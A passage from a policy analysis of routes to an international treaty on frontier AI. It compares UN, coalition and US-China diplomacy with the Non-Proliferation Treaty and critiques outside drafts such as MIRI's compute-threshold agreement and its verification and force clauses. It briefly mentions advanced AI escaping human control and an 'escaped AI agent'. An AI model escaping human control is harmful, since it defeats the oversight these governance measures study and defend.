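China was already stating a preference for the UN in 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on access to AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Besides working through the UN, China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues report.

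The United States objects to global regulation and international control of AI, but it still sends officials to UN meetings and negotiates with China. China supports UN talks, but that support has required little of it so far because the UN is not close to adopting any binding limit on Chinese developers. China's willingness to accept inspectors under a UN treaty remains untested.

The Security Council could in theory bind all states to rules on AI without ratification. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so both would have to agree first.

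### Starting with a coalition

A group of willing states can avoid these arguments about the UN and accept demanding rules straight away. In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that organisations can achieve deeper cooperation if they start with the keenest states and admit others gradually, because the strict rules are already in place when the less keen states join.

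The closest thing to such a group on frontier AI formed around the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway promoted in September 2026, just before the General Assembly's debate. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text, and twenty-two leaders and ministers signed it. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the others came from twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The text remained open to leaders of other countries.

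The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
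3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

None of this opens treaty talks. The signatories named no forum, deadline or negotiating mandate, and exploring an institution falls well short of agreeing to negotiate its statute. The first request also asks companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory for all of them.

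The appeal provides a list of governments that might sponsor a proposal. Its most ambitious request goes to all UN members, so the appeal links the coalition and universal routes more than it competes with the UN.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, followed on 9 November. It cites the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and the Security Council meeting among the efforts it builds on. Its supporters describe a consensus on three aims: a clear and predictable regulatory framework; quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification; and rigorous evaluation standards. They pledge a "structured framework for cooperation" based on three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools.

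That is more operational than the September appeal, but setting up a framework for cooperation does not open a treaty negotiation. Policymakers, researchers and developers jointly made the commitment to common evaluation, so governments would still have to turn any resulting standards into obligations to one another.

On the day Finland published the appeal, OpenAI proposed a different kind of international coalition, led by the United States, to coordinate AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). OpenAI would itself have to follow those standards. By the arithmetic above, this coalition is a much stronger starting point, because American membership raises the maximum coverage from about 10 per cent to as much as 85 per cent.

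The United States leads a coalition on a related subject. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and its founding declaration is not binding. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The United States can therefore assemble a group of states on AI, but it has done so mainly to promote supply and growth.

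One objection to a coalition like the Finnish and Norwegian one is that it leaves out the states that matter most. The United States and China did not sign the appeal, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among its original supporters. Strict rules on a tenth of the world's computing power might only move a few training runs elsewhere.

Defenders of starting with a coalition reasonably reply that computing power is not the only leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Commission has influence over access to a very large market. A coalition could also do useful preparatory work. If twenty governments agreed on how to report a serious incident or test a model before release, and then tried the procedures on each other, later negotiators would have procedures that had been shown to work. The governments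 would lose little by running these trials, even if the larger powers never joined.

Rival coalitions are a greater worry. China's new organisation and Pax Silica have different members and aims, and each could develop its own standards. A state that has built its rules around one set of standards will find it hard to switch. A coalition that hopes to grow into a universal treaty therefore has reason to let outsiders comment on its text early, although each outsider it consults brings back some of the trade-off that the coalition was trying to avoid.

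### Starting with the United States and China

Two governments can bargain more frankly than 190. The United States and China also have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty limiting frontier training would have little effect without them, and any limit they both accepted would cover most of the activity at once.

The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials had discussed AI in trade consultations shortly before the visit. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and the two sides will hold another exchange by November. Xinhua's *China,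 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account from the Chinese side.

In the two versions, Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said the leaders had agreed on, while the Chinese state agency kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial in a press release but would matter in a treaty, because the definition of the technology determines which systems the rules apply to.

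This was not a treaty and set no limits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and an alert about an escaped AI agent is of little use unless someone is assigned to respond.

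The November exchange seems to have been between the leaders, Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists shared methods for testing models among the expected results. Bessent's account afterwards focused on military AI and did not describe separate talks between officials or an agreement on testing.

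According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Negotiators drafting a treaty would have to choose between them.

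At the same summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those disputes remained unresolved after the meeting, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

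Critics of starting with two powers can raise three objections. The dialogue between the two governments developed alongside a trade truce and could collapse if the truce does. The two governments may agree on rules that suit them both but disadvantage other countries, such as restrictions on who else can train powerful models. The other 190 or so states would also have no reason to regard a privately negotiated agreement as their own.

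But modest agreements between rivals are sometimes followed by larger ones. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later, they and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could join. Talks on testing had gone on for years, so the hotline did not cause the test ban, but the sequence suggests that a crisis channel and a binding agreement can come out of the same period of diplomacy. The best reply to the objection that two-power talks exclude other states is a treaty that the same two powers drafted a few years later.

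### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the routes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons began in the General Assembly. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 it set out principles for the negotiators, including an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons.

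The talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen states that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Soviet bloc and eight to neither, though France never took its seat. Each superpower presented a draft in 1965. They disagreed mainly about whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany, and they took about two years, much of it in private talks, to agree on wording.

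On 24 August 1967 they tabled separate but identical drafts. The other states then spent almost ten months changing them.

| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | An empty article | Non-nuclear states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty on every party to negotiate in good faith |
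| Civil nuclear technology | A right to use it and to take part in exchanges | Also a duty to facilitate exchanges, with regard for developing areas |
| Duration | Unlimited | Twenty-five years, followed by a decision on extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if most parties want them |

Mexico pressed for the duties on disarmament and on sharing civil technology. Italy objected to a treaty without an end date. The inspection article was initially blank because several Western European countries already had a joint inspectorate and did not want to lose it. The final version therefore lets states conclude inspection agreements jointly or individually. The superpowers made further changes in the spring of 1968, while the General Assembly debated the text. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

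Despite these changes, the superpowers kept the central bargain, in which five states could keep their nuclear weapons and everyone else gave up the option. Non-nuclear states that wanted a guarantee of protection in the treaty got a separate Security Council resolution instead. India, which had taken part in the Geneva talks from the start, considered the result unbalanced and never joined. France and China stayed out until 1992. Even so, the treaty entered into force in 1970, and nearly every state eventually joined.

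This is good evidence that a text written by two powers need not exclude other states if they can amend it before adoption. It also fits Gilligan's point about different obligations, since non-nuclear states accepted a strict rule with inspections while the nuclear powers accepted a vague duty to negotiate. A single strict rule for both groups would almost certainly have failed.

The comparison is weakest on the point that matters most for AI, which is whom the treaty would restrain. The superpowers agreed in 1967 because the nuclear treaty mainly restrained other countries. A limit on frontier training would fall first on American and Chinese developers, and each government would have to trust or inspect its main rival. An AI treaty modelled closely on the nuclear one might instead let the United States and China continue while everyone else accepted restrictions. The 118 countries outside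 the earlier initiatives would have little reason to sign such a treaty without a generous share of the benefits, such as access to computing power and advanced models.

Washington and Beijing also have no common text yet, though they have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. Other governments don't need to wait for that text. In 1965 the General Assembly set principles for the superpowers to follow before they had agreed on a draft, and the third request in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could become a similar resolution on AI. After the Second Committee's vote, the sponsors of such a resolution would be wise to consult widely before putting it to the Assembly.

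## AI treaty drafts written outside governments

Governments have no common text for a treaty on frontier AI, but several groups outside government have written their own drafts. An outside draft, or model treaty, is treaty text written by people or organizations that do not represent a state. Unlike other advocacy, it contains operative articles, which are numbered provisions on what each party must do, in wording that a state could accept, delete or amend.

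### Letters, policy papers and articles

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* suggests four core components for a treaty: limits on the computing power used to train a model, a joint safety laboratory, access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance. A government could endorse that list, but its lawyers would have little to amend, because the letter doesn't specify a number for the limits or require anyone to enforce them.

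*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) turns the same idea into a treaty article. Each state undertakes to prohibit AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). A delegation that found this limit too low could propose 10^26, and one that wanted to exempt its armed forces could propose deleting the word "military".

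The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want international rules against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. They suggest that nations could draft these red lines and eventually negotiate a binding treaty, but they leave the drafting to others. Lists of principles, such as the OECD's 2019 recommendation, contain agreed wording, but it mostly describes aims rather than duties that another state could check.

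A policy paper explains what a treaty should contain and why. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a policy paper despite its name, because it lists recommended provisions and contains no treaty articles.

*The A.I. Accords* (Artificial Intelligence Accords, 2026) is harder to classify. It opens with a preamble, as treaties do, but covers a much wider subject that includes human rights, peace and human flourishing. Its publishers call it a "model international policy instrument" and a "jumping-off point" for others to rebuild, which suggests a declaration of policy more than a treaty for ratification.

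### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed AI draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

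Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and each must prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test a system for that before it existed, so in practice states would enforce the training limits. The draft has them presume that any developer that exceeds those limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

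| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

These limits are lower than what developers were already using. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times that amount. The draft lets people keep running such models but not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

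A second limit applies to hardware. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must keep the chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The hardware limit follows from the training limits. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. A small laboratory with sixteen H100s, which it would not have to declare, could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in roughly 630,000 seconds, or just over a week. Reaching the ban at 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

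Each party would have 120 days after the agreement entered into force to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary and hand over a register of the chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not establish what a facility's chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch them off.

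The draft also restricts research, which is probably its most intrusive feature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP run five years later with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore bans or controls work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while permitting research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

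Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and the budget by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and propose threshold changes, which any Council member could veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for thirty days.

Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Council agreed by consensus, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. A country could face at most twenty such inspections a year.

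Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A state should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before acting. It must publicly explain its purpose and targets and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not annex territory.

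The Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and a review conference of all parties meets every three years. The agreement has no end date. A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

### Clauses taken from earlier treaties

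Scher and colleagues name a precedent for almost every article. Most come from arms control.

| Part of the draft | Earlier treaty | What the draft borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble and basic duty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A warning of catastrophe, together with access to peaceful benefits |
| Caps on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A numerical limit, which in 1974 was 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests |
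| Register of chips | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922; START I, 1991 | Inventories of ships and exchanges of data on where missiles are |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Continuous monitoring at a factory's perimeter |
| Use of satellites and other remote sensing | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | A duty not to interfere with the other side's monitoring |
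| Challenge inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Visits on request and deadlines for explanations |
| Review conferences | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Regular reviews, every three years instead of five |
| Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention | The "extraordinary events" clause, with twelve months' notice instead of ninety days |

Borrowing from earlier treaties makes the text look familiar to diplomats and shows that governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. As Scher and colleagues point out, this precedent does not establish that the same measures would work for AI. A missile is visible from a satellite and has one purpose, whereas the same chip can run a customer service chatbot and train a new model on the same day.

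The precedents are also weakest for the boldest clauses. For the research restrictions, the main model is an American statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret as soon as anyone produced it. For Protective Actions, the commentary cites the Security Council's powers and events including the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these is a treaty in which states gave one another advance permission to attack outsiders. The duty to surrender chips on withdrawal also goes further than the withdrawal clauses Scher and colleagues found.

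### How the other proposals compare

Besides MIRI's draft, the compute-cap treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, there is the 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues attribute it to Tolga Bilge, and Miotti lists it as a "treaty blueprint" and a source of some of the compute-cap treaty's principles.

| | MIRI draft (2025) | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Safety and Cooperation treaty (2023) | Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) |
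|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Fifteen articles | Fourteen articles | Treaty blueprint | Recommended provisions, no articles |
| Controls begin at | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | A level for national AI safety institutes to set |
| Ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No fixed ban; a pause if the institutes find unacceptable risk |
| Exceptions to the limits | Activities the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology | None in the text | A joint laboratory may train models between the two limits | None for an international laboratory |

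The main disagreement is about what would make a large training run acceptable. Bilge would put such runs in a joint laboratory, which could also work on safety. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave companies in charge of development but give safety institutes the authority to have it paused. MIRI considers neither arrangement enough because, in its view, no regulator or international body knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. A joint laboratory would end the race between companies without solving that problem. But if good testing turned out to make the risk manageable, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give up far fewer of AI's benefits.

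Two of the proposals use the same figure, 10^24, but differ in two major ways. The compute-cap treaty bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so states would have to withdraw dozens of models already in service. It also counts only operations in 32-bit format, which is relatively precise. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats and could argue that little of it counts. MIRI's draft closes that loophole by counting either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

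Miotti's draft includes the formal provisions a treaty needs. They cover signature, ratification, accession and six official languages, and name the UN Secretary-General as depositary. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI developer. Scholefield and colleagues think their own treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

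### What such a text is good for

None of the drafters expects governments to sign a draft as it stands. Miotti offers a "useful template for global leaders". Scher and colleagues call theirs an illustrative example and write that "the parties involved should draft the agreement", with negotiation and expert review. They say many of their numbers are best guesses that "should still be treated only as guesses". They also expect governments to divide the subject among several agreements.

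A complete text can still help to show that an agreement is feasible. For example, the chip limit has to be low enough to prevent a secret training run but high enough not to affect hobbyists, and the arithmetic for sixteen H100s suggests that a limit can do both. It is less certain that inspectors could enforce it. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft makes a good case that governments could find most large facilities, but a much weaker case that they could find every cluster it covers.

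Drafting also exposes problems that a declaration can leave out. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would be unlikely to accept it as a party. To cover its factories, Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. They also found that their definition of AI might cover a spellchecker, and that armed forces would want inspectors kept away from their data centres. Negotiators would face the same problems, so having them written down saves time.

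The third use is to supply wording. A government that rejected the draft could still copy its definition of a chip cluster, which covers chips in different buildings if fast connections link them. This may be the most valuable use in the long run, because writing technical definitions takes specialist knowledge that foreign ministries often lack.

Finally, a draft helps campaigners answer the complaint that nobody has explained how a ban on superintelligence would work. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a prohibition, and Scher and colleagues presented their report as a description of what it could look like in practice.

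Writing a draft for campaigning can make it less suitable for other uses, though. The preamble of MIRI's draft expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could not honestly sign that sentence, even though Scher and colleagues themselves treat a 10 per cent chance as reason enough to act. Changing "would" to "could" would not weaken the agreement's legal force, and would open it to states mainly worried about cyberattacks or unemployment.

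### Whether the authors know enough about treaties

MIRI admitted in its earlier version that the drafters were "not well-versed in international law", and this shows in places in the November draft. The draft sets deadlines that run from its entry into force, but none of its fifteen articles specifies when it enters into force or how a state signs or ratifies it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the agreement would then take effect only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. The agreement is meant to start with two countries and grow, so this rule could cause long delays if other governments joined the talks.

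The verb in each party's commitment not to develop superintelligence also changed, from "shall not" in the September version to "does not" in the November version. Treaty lawyers normally use "shall" for a binding duty. Judges look to the wording for an intention to be bound, as in the Bata case, so the September version was the safer way to create a binding duty.

A ministry's legal department could repair defects like these in an afternoon, probably by copying the missing clauses from another treaty. Working out how many chips to exempt would take much longer. Inexperience matters more when it affects who holds power under the agreement, because the effects of a voting rule may be less obvious than a missing clause.

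### A council of two

MIRI's September draft would have created an agency much like existing ones, with a conference in which every party had a vote. Its council would have consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region. The November draft replaced this structure with a council of the United States and China, to which other countries may be added later.

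| Decision | September 2025 version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the fifteen-member council | Consensus of the United States and China |
| Budget | Conference of all parties | The two-member council, whose members also pay for it |
| Change to a training threshold | Council majority if consensus fails | Technical body, subject to either country's veto |

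Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by arguing that an agreement can adapt more quickly when fewer states have to approve a change, and they leave its eventual membership to negotiation. Since any useful limit needs both countries' cooperation, formal equality among 190 members might only hide which states hold power.

Other governments would still have good reason to object. They could attend the Council's discussions only by invitation. The Council would not have to adopt the amendments they recommended, and it could amend their obligations without their agreement. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it. Treaties can depart from that rule, but most parliaments would be reluctant to ratify a text that two foreign governments could rewrite. The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect,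 because its training limits apply equally to the two leading powers.

The more serious defect is that the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because these inspections need consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates with continuous monitoring at declared facilities, protection for whistleblowers and each power's own intelligence gathering. A veto would also look suspicious. But challenge inspections are meant to check undeclared sites, and there the draft gives the least assurance about the two countries most able to cheat. The simplest correction would be to take away a member's vote on inspections of its own territory.

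### Force against states that never joined

Article XII, on Protective Actions, creates the most difficult legal problem. Treaties do not bind outsiders, so a non-party that trained a large model would not be breaking this one. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept it against a data centre whose product might become dangerous.

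Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way when they feel threatened. They argue that an explicit clause makes deterrence more credible and allows the agreement to set limits, such as banning annexation and requiring a public explanation. This argument has some merit, since an attack with published conditions for ending it is less likely to escalate than one without them.

But the safeguards depend on weak procedures. A state can act on its own assessment of the evidence, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. If a finding of misuse needs the same consensus as the Council's other decisions, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The other parties would already have promised not to retaliate. Governments outside the agreement might reasonably see Article XII as a threat to bomb them with the signatories' approval.

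The clause could probably be removed with little loss. States would keep whatever right of self-defence the Charter gives them, and they would still have an incentive to join because the draft denies AI chips to non-members in most cases. Scher and colleagues themselves note that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. The compute-cap treaty is more conventional and has states report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council, although a permanent member could veto any action there.

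### How the restrictions would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance, examines how such an agreement should end. An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose, or a state can withdraw before it has. Finke reviewed earlier arms and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, START I and the Paris Agreement, and found that none contained criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly had rules for withdrawal by individual states.

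MIRI's draft also sets no conditions in its articles for lifting the restrictions. The accompanying report by Scher and colleagues suggests possible conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. Either of the two powers could veto a rise in the thresholds, and so keep the limits in place indefinitely. The text of the compute-cap treaty, by contrast, allows a future agency to lift the ban once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. That condition is vague, but negotiators could work on it.

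Finke explains that a precise condition is hard to write because it should track the danger, but the measures that do this best, such as progress in safety research, are difficult to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safe. Companies would also try to satisfy whatever test the treaty contained, whether or not that reduced the risk.

Finke would postpone the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. That would let signatories respond if an outsider began to catch up.

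This gives states more reason to sign, but it also rewards delay. A government that regretted joining could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, while its companies prepared for what they would do afterward. MIRI's draft has no end date, which avoids this problem.

The notice periods for withdrawal, twelve months in MIRI's draft and four in Finke's proposal, may matter less than whether a departing state keeps its chips. On MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about twelve days. A state that kept its data centres could therefore exceed the limit almost as soon as any notice period ended. This is a strong argument for MIRI's rule that a departing state must first give up its large clusters. However, the United States and China seem unlikely to obey that rule during a crisis serious enough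 to make them leave.

Scher and colleagues mention devices that would work without a departing state's goodwill, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips. Finke assumes that no such system exists. If engineers could build one that both sides trusted, a long agreement that is hard to leave would become much more realistic. Without one, states seem more likely to sign a shorter agreement with regular renewal, though it would offer less protection.

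### From the present to adoption

Scher and colleagues set out six stages that could lead to their agreement and beyond it, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information on powerful systems and data centres each year, and give notice of major training runs.
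3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence with safeguards in place.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. As the two governments described it, their agreement did not cover data centres or advance notice of training runs. The jump from the third stage to the fourth is much larger than the others, since it takes the two countries from testing verification to halting frontier training.

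MIRI's *Summary* of the draft responds to the objection that governments lack the political will by saying that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". A serious accident or a surge of public support could change governments' views quickly, and a prepared text would then be useful. This is a fair argument for having a draft ready, though it includes no estimate of how likely such a change is.

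No government appears to have presented any of these drafts as its own in an official forum. MIRI's summary names no sponsor, and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal contained no treaty text. The former presidents and ministers who support the call for red lines no longer speak for their countries.

A government could use this work without defending all fifteen articles. It could present the register of large chip clusters as a separate proposal, with a higher threshold and no research ban or military clause. This would commit states to disclosure before they had agreed on any limit, and give later negotiators the information they needed to set one.

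## How an outside draft becomes a negotiating text

A government that wanted to use part of an outside draft, such as MIRI's register of large chip clusters, would have to get other states to negotiate on it. Forums have different rules, and governments sometimes merge or skip steps, but the usual route in UN treaty-making looks like this:

| Step | Who decides | How an outside draft can be lost |
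|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | One government | No government takes it up, or the sponsor loses interest |
| Official circulation | The sponsor, under the forum's rules | Nobody responds |
| Negotiating mandate | The forum's member states | The mandate covers another subject or allows only discussion |
| Preparatory meetings | A committee of states | The committee invites rival proposals |
| Choice of negotiating text | The states, often on the chair's advice | The chair or secretariat writes a new text |
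| Article-by-article talks | Delegations | Amendments remove the main duties |
| Legal and language review | Government lawyers and UN editors | A small change in wording weakens a duty |
| Adoption | The negotiating states | Objections or too few votes stop the whole treaty |

A single willing government can complete only the first two steps.

### Sponsorship and official circulation

Outside authors need a government to sponsor their text because most forums accept formal proposals only from states. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024), a guide for diplomats, explains that observers can suggest wording to delegates in the corridors but usually cannot propose it in the meeting. One working group under the Convention on Biological Diversity does let observers present proposals if a member state supports them. Authors need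 a sponsor for as long as the talks last, because any later correction to their text must also come from a government.

A cautious sponsor can begin with a "non-paper", an informal document with no official number, to see how others react. A conference room paper is more formal, with a number and the name of the government or group behind it, but it lapses when the meeting ends. A sponsor can also ask the UN Secretary-General to circulate a text to every member state.

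Costa Rica took that last route in 1997 with a model Nuclear Weapons Convention. The drafters included lawyers, scientists, physicians and former diplomats, according to *Nuclear Weapons Convention*, a page from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. After they revised it, Costa Rica submitted the new version to a preparatory committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a working paper, *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007). In their *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008), Costa Rica and Malaysia then asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to circulate it again. Ban called it "a good point of departure" in a 2008 speech, quoted in *Negotiations for a NWC or Package of Agreements* (2015). The two governments submitted it once more, to a UN working group, as *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2013).

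Sponsorship and circulation can do little more than this for a text. Over sixteen years, the model had two loyal sponsors, several UN document numbers and the Secretary-General's praise, but states never opened negotiations on it. Circulating a draft puts it in front of delegations and gives them a document number to cite, but it doesn't commit the UN, or any state except perhaps the sponsor, to the contents.

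Sponsors therefore need allies before they ask for a mandate. Who sponsors a text can also matter, as the divided vote on Russia's AI resolution in November 2026 suggests. Two or three governments from different regions would probably be safer sponsors for an AI text than one government with many rivals.

### What the words of a mandate promise

A negotiating mandate is the decision by which states authorise talks and set their subject, aim, rules and deadline. Diplomats bargain hard over its verbs and the noun that follows them.

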